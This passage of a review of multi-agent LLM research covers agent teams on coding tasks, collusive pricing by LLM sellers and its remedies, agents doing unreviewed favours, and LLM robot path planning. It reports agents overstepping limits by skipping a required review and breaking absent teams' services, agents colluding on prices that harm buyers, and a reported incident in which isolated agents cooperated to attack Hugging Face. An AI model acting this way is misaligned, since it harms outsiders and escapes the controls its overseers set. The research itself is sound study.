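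Results from larger software projects also give some support to teams. In the main study by Du's group, a single agent fully met 8% of the groups of requirements. An ordinary team of eight met 16%, but it used about 13 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that developers pay for). Relic met 20% with about twice as many tokens as the single agent.

Researchers disagree about whether teams outperform single agents on shorter tasks when both have the same computing budget. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, and found that it only tied with a single agent even when the team had two to three times the computing power. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that carefully tuned teams did outperform a single agent, and got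 the best results when several models answered and another combined their answers. Tuning may explain the difference. If so, a team set up without much testing would probably do no better than a single agent.

Developers already use teams of agents in products. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) charts OpenAI's scores on a test of command-line work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.9 with subagents and 88.8 alone, but the chart doesn't show how much more computing it used with subagents.

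How closely the parts of a job depend on each other probably matters most. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 14 pairs of features that overlapped heavily. A single agent succeeded on 5 pairs. Two agents that took turns, with the second building on the first one's finished code, also succeeded on 5, but two agents working at the same time succeeded on only 2. The best result was 8, when the agents took turns and the first left an automatic test that the second had to keep passing. On another 14 pairs, where the second agent had not been breaking the first one's work, these tests lowered the total from 9 to 8.

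When the parts were truly separate, working at the same time halved the time needed and both features still worked. Developers often can't tell in advance whether the parts are separate, because nobody knows exactly which lines will change until the code is written. The project therefore let the agents work at the same time, checked whether their changes merged cleanly, and had them take turns if they didn't. All 20 benchmark pairs in this test ended up taking turns, as we would expect from tasks designed to clash.

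## Cooperation that harms outsiders

When Bill and Rose swap caps, nobody else is worse off. Two shops whose pricing agents stop undercutting each other are also cooperating, but their customers pay higher prices as a result, which makes it collusion. The customers usually have no agent in the game, so their losses don't appear in any agent's payoffs.

### How sellers can keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs them 10. In each period, 100 buyers want one lamp each and will pay up to 20. They go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge 20, each sells 50 lamps and earns 500. If one drops its price to 19.99, it sells all 100 and earns 999, and the other earns nothing.

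If the shops competed only once, each would have a reason to undercut any price much above 10, so both would charge about 10 and earn almost nothing. Economists call the price in this Nash equilibrium the competitive price. When both shops charge 20 instead, they take 1,000 per period that the buyers would otherwise have kept.

When the shops meet repeatedly, permanent retaliation can keep the price high, as it did for Bill and Rose. With a discount factor of *d*, charging 20 forever is worth 500/(1 − *d*). Undercutting earns about 1,000 once and nothing afterwards, because both shops then charge 10. Charging 20 is at least as good when *d* is 1/2 or more.

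With *n* shops, each earns 1,000/*n* at the high price, but a shop that undercuts the others still earns about 1,000. The high price holds if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 2/3 for three shops, 3/4 for four and 4/5 for five. Collusion should therefore become harder as the number of sellers grows.

The same thresholds apply to any price between 10 and 20. At 15, for example, two shops earn 250 each and one that undercuts earns about 500, so *d* must again be at least 1/2. Patient sellers can therefore sustain any price in this range, but the thresholds don't determine which one they will choose. Sellers who cannot talk to each other have to find a common price by watching what the others charge.

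### High prices without instructions to collude

Language models can collude without being asked to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two LLM agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It didn't know how demand depended on price, couldn't send messages, and had no information that its rival was a computer. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

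The products in this market differ slightly, so a seller that undercuts its rival attracts many, but not all, of the rival's customers. With a unit cost of $1, the competitive price is about $1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is about $1.92. The agents quickly and consistently settled on prices above the competitive price. The main experiments used GPT-4, but Fish and colleagues later found the same pattern with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

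Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect. One version told agents not to undermine profitability, and another said that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Both led to prices that were too high, but the first raised them further and brought the firms' total profit close to the monopoly level. A shopkeeper could easily write that instruction without intending collusion.

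The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and reran the simulations from that round. The agents then charged substantially more.

The effect is weaker in some other models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the wording about profitability, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the wording about sales, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

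The way a company sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, as in the lamp example. Agents that chose a price every round, using a full record that included the rival's prices, kept prices high. Those that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

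Companies increasingly let software improve an agent's instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had one LLM, the optimiser, study the records of simulated markets and rewrite the general advice given to two sellers' agents. After three rewrites, the sellers' prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. The advice, which included keeping a steady discount relative to the rival, also worked in markets the optimiser had not seen. But total profit hardly changed, so the optimiser mostly made existing collusion more stable. Both sellers received the same advice, as they might if they bought their software from one supplier, so the experiment does not show what would happen if each optimised its own instructions against the other.

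### More sellers and different sellers

The lamp example suggests that having more sellers should protect buyers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using copies of a small open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They counted prices as settled once all sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. The table shows averages over ten runs. The competitive prices come from the study's demand formula, which gives a lower price for more sellers.

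| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | not within 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Five sellers never settled on a common price, which is the main evidence that competition breaks up collusion. But buyers still overpaid. With five sellers, the lowest price on offer in the last round averaged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, which makes $1.51 look only 3% too high. It was about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, even though it counts only the lowest prices on offer.

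Buyers fared worse with three sellers than with two. The three sellers settled on a price of $2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three firms in this market. The agents may also have found $2.00 easy to agree on because it is a round number.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that five sellers failed because they had trouble predicting one another. With three sellers, the agents wrote confidently about matching the others' price, but with five they wrote mostly about the danger of being undercut. Impatience probably does not explain the failure, because the instructions gave a discount factor of 0.95, which would be enough for 20 shops in the lamp example.

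Keppo's group also paired agents that differed in some way:

| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| A patient agent and one that cares only about the current round | 10% |
| An agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| An LLM agent and an older type of learning program | 2–8%, never settled |

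Access to the rival's prices matters because sellers can't punish a price cut they don't notice. Suppose a lamp shop notices its rival's undercutting only with probability *q*. Sustaining the high price then requires a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + *q*), by the formula in the same paper. This is 1/2 if the shop always notices and 2/3 if it notices half the time. If it never notices, the high price can't be sustained, however patient the sellers are.

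The paper describes collusion as fragile, but it seems less fragile with a more capable model. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when one agent cared only about the current round, and 42% above it when one could not see its rival's prices. These prices harmed buyers, but all three were also above the monopoly price, so the sellers would have earned more by charging less.

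Using models from different companies does not reliably reduce collusion either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets with four sellers, each run by a small model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, although the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive.

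The effect of mixing models depended mostly on which models were included. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and markets that included it were more collusive than would be expected from how each model behaved in single-model markets. But Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which took its customers by charging a few cents less. A regulator that penalised only the seller that raised prices first would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

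Lee's sellers differed only in their models, but in the study by Keppo's group, differences in goals, information and type of algorithm lowered prices most. Two shops that buy pricing agents from different suppliers may still give them the same goal and public price data, which could keep prices high. Evidence from German petrol stations is consistent with this worry, since margins rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

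### Whether anyone enforces the high price

In the lamp example, each shop charges 20 because it expects retaliation if it charges less. In an experiment, agents might instead charge 20 out of habit, and each would keep doing so even if its rival cut its price to 19. Either agent could then profit by undercutting the other, and the high price lasts only because neither tries it. Buyers pay 20 in both cases, so the cause can't be identified from past prices alone.

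Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found a way to tell whether a seller punishes another's price cut or keeps its own price high from habit. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original. If both sellers charge $1.81 and one cuts to $1.63, a rival that retaliates might charge $1.63 in the next round, while one that acts from habit will stay at $1.81. A rival that only maximises its current profit will also lower its price a little, so Tran and Yu counted a response as punishment only if the rival lowered its price by more than that and the first seller did not profit from the cut.

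They used this test to study agents trained with reinforcement learning, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. The results depended on which other agents the model interacted with during training.

| Training partner | Price when two copies meet | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Near the competitive price | None |
| A program that copies its last price | Slightly above the monopoly price | None |
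| A program that often undercuts | Slightly above the monopoly price in most runs | Matches the cut |

An agent trained against a program that copied its last price learned that price cuts bring retaliation, so it kept its price high. The program never cut its price first, so the agent never learned to retaliate. When two agents trained this way were paired, either could have increased its profit by cutting its price 10%, but neither tried it. Their profits were 1.50 times the competitive level.

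The agent that trained against an undercutting program learned to match its price cuts. In the main example, two copies of this agent earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, almost exactly the same as before, but a 10% cut now lost money. This enforcement was weak, since it appeared in only four of nine training runs, and in the main example cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

No model learned on its own to start the costly price war that would have stopped the undercutting program, because the models almost never tried one. When the researchers forced some price wars during training, the model learned to wage them, but mostly in situations similar to the forced ones. This suggests ordinary training is unlikely to produce a well-enforced cartel in small models, but larger models that explore more could behave differently.

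Of nine LLM pricing agents that were given instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It fully matched a 10% cut, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. This result is weaker than the one Fish and colleagues reported for the same model, perhaps because these sessions lasted only 100 rounds and prices in two of them were still falling at the end.

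Tran and Yu also cast doubt on some of the earlier evidence for punishment. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if agents punished cuts and rewarded increases. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to care only about the current round, and such an agent has no reason to punish anyone. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated, so writing about a price war is not good evidence that an agent would start one.

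### Does it count as collusion?

Researchers disagree about whether high prices count as collusion when nobody enforces them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes the standard view in economics, set out by Joseph Harrington in 2018, that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep their prices up. On this view, if prices are high because sellers have failed to find a better strategy, the result is a mistake that happens to hurt buyers rather than collusion.

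A good argument for this narrow definition is that punishment explains why a high price would survive attempts to undercut it. Without punishment, a seller could cut its price and keep the extra customers, so the high price might not last. High prices also call for different remedies depending on whether punishment sustains them. Hiding rivals' past prices makes retaliation harder, but it would do little about an agent that already ignores those prices.

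Critics of the narrow definition reply that high prices can last even when nothing enforces them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that simple learning programs can become permanently locked into prices above the competitive level without any punishment. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that each consider only their own immediate profit and have no channel for explicit or implicit collusion. Their prices still repeatedly rise to collusive levels. A regulator that tested only for punishment would not detect a problem in either case.

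Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any outcome in which learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without a human designing them to. Keppo and colleagues likewise argue that buyers are harmed by the price, not by the reasoning behind it. Others share this broad concern but use different terms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes a proposal to treat anti-competitive pricing as the general category and collusion as the special case in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains the price. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

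The broad view is more useful for deciding whether there is a problem, since a buyer who pays 20 for a lamp loses the same amount however the sellers arrived at that price. The narrow view helps more in choosing a remedy. The law currently doesn't fit either view very well, because illegal collusion generally requires an agreement between the parties. Sellers whose agents never communicate may therefore be acting lawfully, whether or not the agents punish price cuts.

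### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but it has worked very unevenly. When Keppo's group added such an instruction for two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above the unit cost of $1. Buyers in the simulation benefited, but few firms could stay in business at that price. Firms would also have little reason to give their agents an instruction that cost them most of their profit, and an outsider could not easily check whether they had.

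Garra compared a warning with two stronger measures in markets with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. The table shows results for the wording that had produced the highest prices, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Measure | Price on the scale |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 |
| Damages for overcharging | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 |

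A firm's damages grew with how much and how long it overcharged, and the chance of having to pay them rose with the market price. The agents had no information about this rule except their lower profits, but that was enough to bring prices close to the competitive level. In the lamp example, expected damages of 500 per period would cancel everything a shop earned by charging 20.

The third seller lowered prices most, even though it set its prices at random around the old competitive level and did not try to undercut anyone. But a regulator can't simply create a new competitor, and it can be hard to separate the effect on collusion from the ordinary effect of more competition. Garra ran each condition only seven times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

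In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested published rules backed by sanctions. Agents for two firms chose how much of several products to make, and could collude by leaving each product mostly to one firm. A public document set out which conduct counted as evidence of collusion, what sanctions would follow and how a firm could return to good standing. One program examined the market results for evidence, another applied the sanctions, and a permanent log recorded each decision. The agents could still choose their own quantities.

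Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with this system. A written ban in the agents' instructions, without sanctions, did not reliably reduce collusion. Each condition had 90 runs across three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

It is unclear why a written ban failed here but worked so well for Keppo's group, because the wording, the models and the type of market all differed. A company that relies on an instruction would therefore have to test it with its own agent and market. Damages and sanctions reduce the profit from colluding regardless of the instructions, but they require an authority that can recognise collusion. Researchers running a simulation know the competitive price or quantity exactly, whereas a real authority would have to estimate it and might punish firms that specialise simply because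 each is better at making a different product.

Regulators can also restrict the information that sellers share. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, a company whose software helps landlords set rents, limited the use of competitors' non-public data. The experiment in which one seller could not see its rival's prices supports this approach. But the approach would be difficult to apply to shops, because competitors can usually see the same prices that customers see.

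### Favours that harm absent parties

Agents can also harm outsiders without gaining anything themselves. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which many agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated cooperated and harmed a third party.

Harm can also result from ordinary helpfulness. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate programming tasks in a shared collection of files. Each agent owned some of the files, and services belonging to other teams, which took no part in the experiment, depended on them. One agent's task always required changing a file the other owned, and the rules required an independent review of such changes. The owner could do the other agent a favour by making the change without this review, but earned nothing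 by helping.

Suppose Alice's agent needs a higher limit in a settings file that Bob's agent owns. Bob's agent raises the limit, which makes Alice's feature work but breaks a service owned by Dave's team. Bob's agent could have added a separate setting for Alice and left the old one alone, but Dave's team was not there to ask for this. The researchers built many tasks with this kind of hidden hazard and confirmed that each had a safe alternative that would have helped the requesting agent just as well.

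In the main tests, favours appeared in 58.8% of runs. On tasks with a hidden hazard, 43.7% of favours caused harm. The rates varied greatly between models. Each run began with two practice tasks, and the table lists runs with safe practice tasks separately from runs with hazardous ones.

| Model | Tasks with a favour (safe practice / hazardous practice) | Favours on hazardous tasks that did harm (safe / hazardous practice) |
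|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% / 67% | 50% / 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% / 42% | 70% / 52% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43% / 34% | 75% / 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% / 29% | 0% / 1% |

Claude, a current model, found the safe alternative almost every time but still ignored the review rule in more than a quarter of tasks. The other three models did less harm after practising on hazardous tasks, so part of the problem may be that agents do not expect a small change to affect anyone else. Agents rarely refused to help, and those that did nothing had usually left the request undone without refusing it.

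The researchers also adapted CooperBench, a set of real programming tasks on which pairs of agents had often failed to work together. Favours appeared in 95% of those runs, so an agent can readily help a colleague and still coordinate badly with one. This part of the study did not measure harm to absent teams.

### Limiting agents to their own task

Choudhury and colleagues tested several rules with GPT-6 Luna. Without any extra rule, the model did favours on 86% of tasks. A rule about where agents should send their requests reduced this to 61%, but the share of favours that did harm stayed at about 44%. When a rule limited each agent to changes that its own task required, the favours stopped. This rule worked because it applied to the agent that could do the damage as well as the one that wanted help.

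Under this rule, the agents that needed a change completed none of their tasks, because the test gave them no other way to get it. In an ordinary company they might only have to wait for approval, but a long wait could still be expensive. The researchers therefore also tried to make favours safer without forbidding them, either by penalising harm or by reporting it to the agents afterwards. They tested these measures on tasks that all had a hidden hazard.

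| Measure | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Requesting agent's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 70.5% |
| Report listing recently changed files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 83.0% |
| Report naming the change that did the harm | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 83.5% |

Feedback cut harmful favours by roughly 40–50%, and the requesting agents completed more of their tasks. The penalty prevented about as much harm as the more precise report, but partly because agents helped less often. With either kind of feedback, around one task in five still ended with damage to an absent team. Feedback also arrives only after something has broken, so it suits mistakes that people can easily undo. Where a single mistake could be serious, limiting agents to their own tasks is safer, even if some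 work has to wait.

A compromise would be to let an agent help outside its own task only if the change passed a safety check. Choudhury and colleagues prove that this approach would prevent harm if the check never approved a harmful change and the rest of the system was safe, but did not test it. A check that reliable would have to account for everyone who depends on the changed file, and developers often don't know who they all are.

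## How language models plan for several robots

A safety check is easier to write for robots than for shared files, because a program can calculate where each robot will be at each moment and whether any two will collide. Researchers therefore usually let a language model choose the robots' actions and use ordinary code to check whether the robots can carry them out safely.

### From an instruction to a movement

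The software has three main parts. A language model serves as the robot planner and chooses the sequence of actions. The verifier is a conventional program that checks a proposed plan for collisions or broken constraints before the robots carry it out. The controller turns an approved path into motor commands.

In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026) used this chain to guide two cars in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each car had to visit 2, 5 or 9 places in any order and return to its start. The language model received a road map and produced a list of points to drive through. A route-finding program connected the points into a path. The verifier then calculated the distance between the cars at every moment and rejected the plans if that distance ever fell below 7 metres.

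When the verifier rejected a plan, it sent back the place and time of the predicted conflict. The model then planned a new route for one car while the other kept its route, and this repeated until the verifier found no conflict. The routes were consistently valid when the map listed each junction's neighbours. With only coordinates, some routes were shorter, but others included points that were off the map.

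Plans for robot arms need more checks than plans for cars. *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023), an early system for arms that share a table, used software to check that a plan was in the right format and followed the task's rules, that each arm could reach its target, and that the arms would not hit anything. If a check failed, the software added the reason to the prompts and the language models tried again.

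### Two robots on a grid

*Tensor-Coord* (Rastogi, 2026) gives an example of what a verifier has to catch. Two robots share a 5-by-5 grid. Robot A goes from (0,0) to (4,4), and robot B goes from (4,0) to (0,4). At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Suppose their models plan separately and produce the routes in the second and third columns of the table.

| Step | A, first plan | B, first plan | A, revised | B, revised |
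|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (4,0) | (0,0) | (4,0) |
| 1 | (1,0) | (3,0) | (1,0) | (3,0) |
| 2 | (1,1) | (3,1) | (1,1) | (3,1) |
| 3 | (2,1) | (3,2) | (2,1) | (3,2) |
| 4 | **(2,2)** | **(2,2)** | (2,2) | (3,2), waits |
| 5 | (3,2) | (1,2) | (2,3) | (2,2) |
| 6 | (3,3) | (1,3) | (3,3) | (1,2) |
| 7 | (4,3) | (0,3) | (4,3) | (1,3) |
| 8 | (4,4) | (0,4) | (4,4) | (0,3) |
| 9 | | | | (0,4) |

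Each route is fine on its own, but the verifier reports that A and B would both be at (2,2) at step 4. B's model therefore has B wait at (3,2) for one step and enter (2,2) at step 5.

If A keeps its first plan, it would now move from (2,2) to (3,2) just as B moved the other way. They would never share a cell at the same step, but they would have to drive through each other, so the verifier must also forbid such swaps. A can leave by (2,3) instead and still arrive at step 8, while B arrives one step late. Rastogi's own collision rule forbids only two robots in one cell, so it would have allowed the swap.

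A minimum-distance rule is stricter. If each cell were 5 metres wide, even the revised plans would break the 7-metre rule from the CARLA study, because the robots are only one cell apart at steps 4 and 5.

### One model for all the robots, or one each

In central planning, one model receives all the information and plans for every robot, so it may detect the clash at (2,2) before it writes the routes. Its prompt grows with the number of robots. In separate planning, each robot has its own model, and the models need a way to coordinate their plans, such as a dialogue or a shared verifier.

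Mandi and colleagues gave each robot arm its own GPT-4 agent, and the agents took turns speaking until one proposed a plan for all the arms. The researchers compared this dialogue with a single GPT-4 planner that had every robot's information. Over six tasks with 20 runs each, the central planner succeeded 81% of the time on average and the dialogue 75%. The central planner was much better at packing groceries (82% against 44%), but the dialogue was better at sorting cubes (93% against 70%), where the central planner made mistakes as it tried to satisfy every arm's limits at once.

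Later in 2023, *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared four arrangements on larger teams of up to 32 simulated robots. The table shows GPT-4's success rates over 40 runs per task.

| Task | Dialogue only | Dialogue that starts from a central plan | Central planner only | Central planner with feedback from each robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
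| Moving boxes between cells | 25% | 53% | 75% | 83% |
| Moving boxes, with possible collisions | 0% | 8% | 28% | 58% |
| Warehouse | 0% | 5% | 15% | 63% |
| Lifting boxes together | 53% | 68% | 90% | 100% |

Dialogue alone did worst on every task. The agents often repeated each other or kept proposing the same action. They had little to tell each other because each already had full information about the surroundings. A run also failed if the conversation exceeded GPT-4's limit, which was about 8,000 tokens at the time, so a current model would probably do better.

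In the best arrangement, a central planner proposed a plan that each robot's model could reject, for instance because it would cause a collision. With this checking, successful plans in the lifting task took about 15 times as many calls to the model as with central planning alone, and dialogue took 37 times as many.

Khatana and colleagues made the same comparison in CARLA, with the verifier in place of conversation. Central planning was faster when the cars had few places to visit, but its advantage shrank as the number rose. The times for separate planning are averages over the two cars' models, so the total computing time was twice the reported figure. With either arrangement, it was harder for the cars to finish without a conflict when they had more places to visit. The study had only two cars, so it does not show whether central planning would work poorly with large teams, as it did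 for Chen's group.

### Teams of unlike robots

Dividing a team into small groups is a compromise between the two approaches. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced a system called CLiMRS in *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*. They tested it with one robot arm, three transport vehicles and a humanoid, which had to find parts in several rooms, clear obstacles and assemble a wheeled robot. The robots all have the same goal, so they are coordinating, although the paper calls the method negotiation.

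In each round, a general planner divides the robots into groups and gives each group a subtask. It might send the humanoid to remove an obstacle while a vehicle brings a part to the arm. Each group's manager then assigns actions, and each robot's model checks whether the robot can carry out its assigned actions. If not, the robot stays idle and the reason goes into the next round's prompts.

| System | Success | Average steps |
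|---|---|---|
| CLiMRS | 100% | 8.8 |
| CLiMRS without groups | 65% | 15.5 |
| CLiMRS without feedback | 20% | 16.8 |
| COHERENT, the best earlier system | 70% | 15.8 |
| One central model | 0% | 17.0 |
| Dialogue only | 0% | 17.0 |

The shortest possible solutions took 8 steps on average. A run failed if it took more than about twice the minimum, so the zeros show only that the robots did not finish within that limit. On an easier set of tasks, CLiMRS and COHERENT both succeeded 97.5% of the time, and CLiMRS needed 10.9 steps instead of 12.4. Groups therefore seem to help mainly when several jobs can go on at once. All of these tests were in simulation, and the step counts leave out the models' computing time.

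### Finding conflicts between many plans

Fixing one conflict between robots' plans can cause another, especially as more robots are added. Rastogi's system, Tensor-Coord, has GPT-5 plan separately for each robot, checks the plans for conflicts and asks for new ones, for up to five rounds. It stores the plans in a three-dimensional array with an entry for every robot, step and action. At each step, a robot's chosen action gets 0.8 and the other six possible actions share the remaining 0.2. The system then approximates the array as a sum of simple patterns. If two robots' actions at the same step both fit the patterns badly, it flags a possible conflict and adds an instruction to their prompts, such as to avoid a certain cell at step 4.

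The system removed every conflict in 100% of runs with two robots, 80% with three, 60% with four and 20% with five. Each figure comes from only five runs, and the paper's discussion and table give different rates for three and four robots. In one run with four robots, the number of conflicts rose from 10 to 14 to 16 before falling to zero. When a prompt contained more than about 15 instructions, the model sometimes returned nothing, and the robot waited.

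The mathematics probably does not explain the improvement. The array records the robots' moves but not their positions, and the same moves can cause a collision from one pair of starting cells but not from another. A program can find every clash by comparing the robots' positions at each step. Tensor-Coord left fewer conflicts than a single model that planned for all the robots, but that model had only one attempt. A fairer test would give the single model the same five rounds, with a list of clashes after each.

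### Two robots at a doorway

When two robots with different errands meet at a narrow doorway, one has to let the other go first. They collide if both drive on, and if both wait, they are deadlocked and neither can move towards its goal. In *GAMECHAT*, Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra (2025) had the robots talk about whose errand was more urgent.

In the simulation, two small robots start 2 metres from a doorway or an intersection and drive at up to 0.3 metres per second. Each has a GPT-4o mini agent that is prompted with an errand, such as taking someone to a hospital, an airport or a grocery store. When the robots detect each other, the agents take turns describing their errands while the robots keep moving. Each agent can send at most four messages. If they agree, the robot with the more urgent errand goes first at full speed, and the other slows just enough to reach the doorway as the first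 one clears it.

If both robots are 2 metres from the doorway and the leader is 0.2 metres long, the leader has to drive 2.2 metres to clear it, which takes 7.3 seconds at full speed. The follower can cover its 2 metres in the same time by driving at 0.27 metres per second, only 9% below full speed, and neither robot has to swerve. The controller also blocks any movement that would make the robots collide, whatever the agents agree.

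If the agents can't agree, or the robots get too close while they are still talking, the robot that would reach the doorway first becomes the leader and the other follows. Mahadevan and colleagues prove that this fallback is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Neither robot can gain by changing its speed, because the leader is already driving at full speed and the follower would crash if it went any faster. The follower also can't credibly threaten to drive on regardless, since it would crash too.

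The proof does not cover cases where one robot gives way to another with a more urgent errand. A nearer robot that lets the other go first arrives later than it could have, so the method relies on agents being willing to wait and being honest about their errands.

The researchers ran 18 versions of each setting. Each cell gives the result for the doorway, then for the intersection.

| Method | Deadlocks out of 18 | More urgent robot went first | Urgent robot's time | Last robot's time |
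|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 18 / 6 | – / 50% | – / 11.3 s | – / 12.4 s |
| Earlier method that also prevents deadlocks | 0 / 0 | 50% / 50% | 11.3 s / 12.6 s | 12.4 s / 15.0 s |
| GameChat without conversation | 0 / 0 | 50% / 50% | 10.7 s / 10.8 s | 11.3 s / 11.6 s |
| GameChat, agreement before the conflict | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% | 10.4 s / 10.2 s | 11.5 s / 11.8 s |
| GameChat, still talking during the conflict | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% | 10.5 s / 10.3 s | 11.6 s / 11.9 s |

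No robots collided under any method. Without any conversation, the controller prevented the deadlocks and achieved most of the time savings. Talking beforehand got the urgent robot to its goal 0.3 to 0.6 seconds earlier but delayed the last robot by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

Robots that knew each other's priority from the start did exactly as well as robots that agreed before the conflict. A number for urgency would therefore have worked just as well if every manufacturer used the same scale, but with language nobody has to agree on a scale in advance. In a separate test, the model ranked a fire truck heading to a burning apartment above an ambulance heading to the emergency room, though nobody had programmed this rule.

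The agents achieved the perfect score after a good deal of work on the prompts. At first, they forgot their errands, made up instructions and lost track of what they had agreed. Their conversations took 2.8 seconds on average. The robots moved less than a metre in that time, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel 38 metres.

With three to five robots, conversations between every pair would take too many calls to the model. Instead, each robot announces its errand, ranks all the errands and shares its ranking. The robots then combine the rankings by comparing errands two at a time. They went through the doorway in the right order every time. The last robot needed 12.5 seconds with three robots and 14.6 seconds with five.

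### When priorities change on the way

*FACA* (Singh and Chandra, 2025) uses a similar conversation for robots whose priorities change during the trip. Four or eight simulated robots cross a circle 50 metres in radius, in some tests through a narrow gap. The controller steers each robot as if the goal attracted it and the other robots pushed it sideways. Two robots that meet therefore circle each other as if at a roundabout, and the one with the less urgent task makes the larger detour.

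Over 100 simulations, the robots always arrived in order of their final priorities when they could talk and never did when they couldn't. This mostly shows that robots need some way to learn about new priorities, and a short radio message could have conveyed them.

Conversation hardly changed the time the robots took to get through the gap. Four robots took 2.88 seconds with it and 2.95 without, and eight took 3.13 seconds with it and 3.00 without. With a more standard controller, four robots took 7.9 seconds when they talked and 4.8 when they didn't. In open space, conversation cut the time for four robots from 8.8 seconds to 2.5, but it is unclear why it would help so much there and not at the gap.

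The times themselves are not realistic. A robot that crosses the circle in 2.9 seconds travels at about 125 kilometres per hour. GameChat's conversations with the same model took about as long as the whole trip, so the simulated clock probably excluded the models' response time. Singh and Chandra did not report how often the robots deadlocked.

### What language adds to path planning

Programs such as conflict-based search already solve problems like the grid example, so a language model adds nothing there. Conflict-based search plans each robot's route separately, finds the first clash, and tries forbidding each of the two robots in turn from entering that cell at that step. Given an exact map and exact goals, it finds the best set of routes, although it can take extremely long with many robots. Language models are much less reliable at the same job. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot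 Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 found routes for eight robots only 20% of the time on a map with rooms, and never in a maze.

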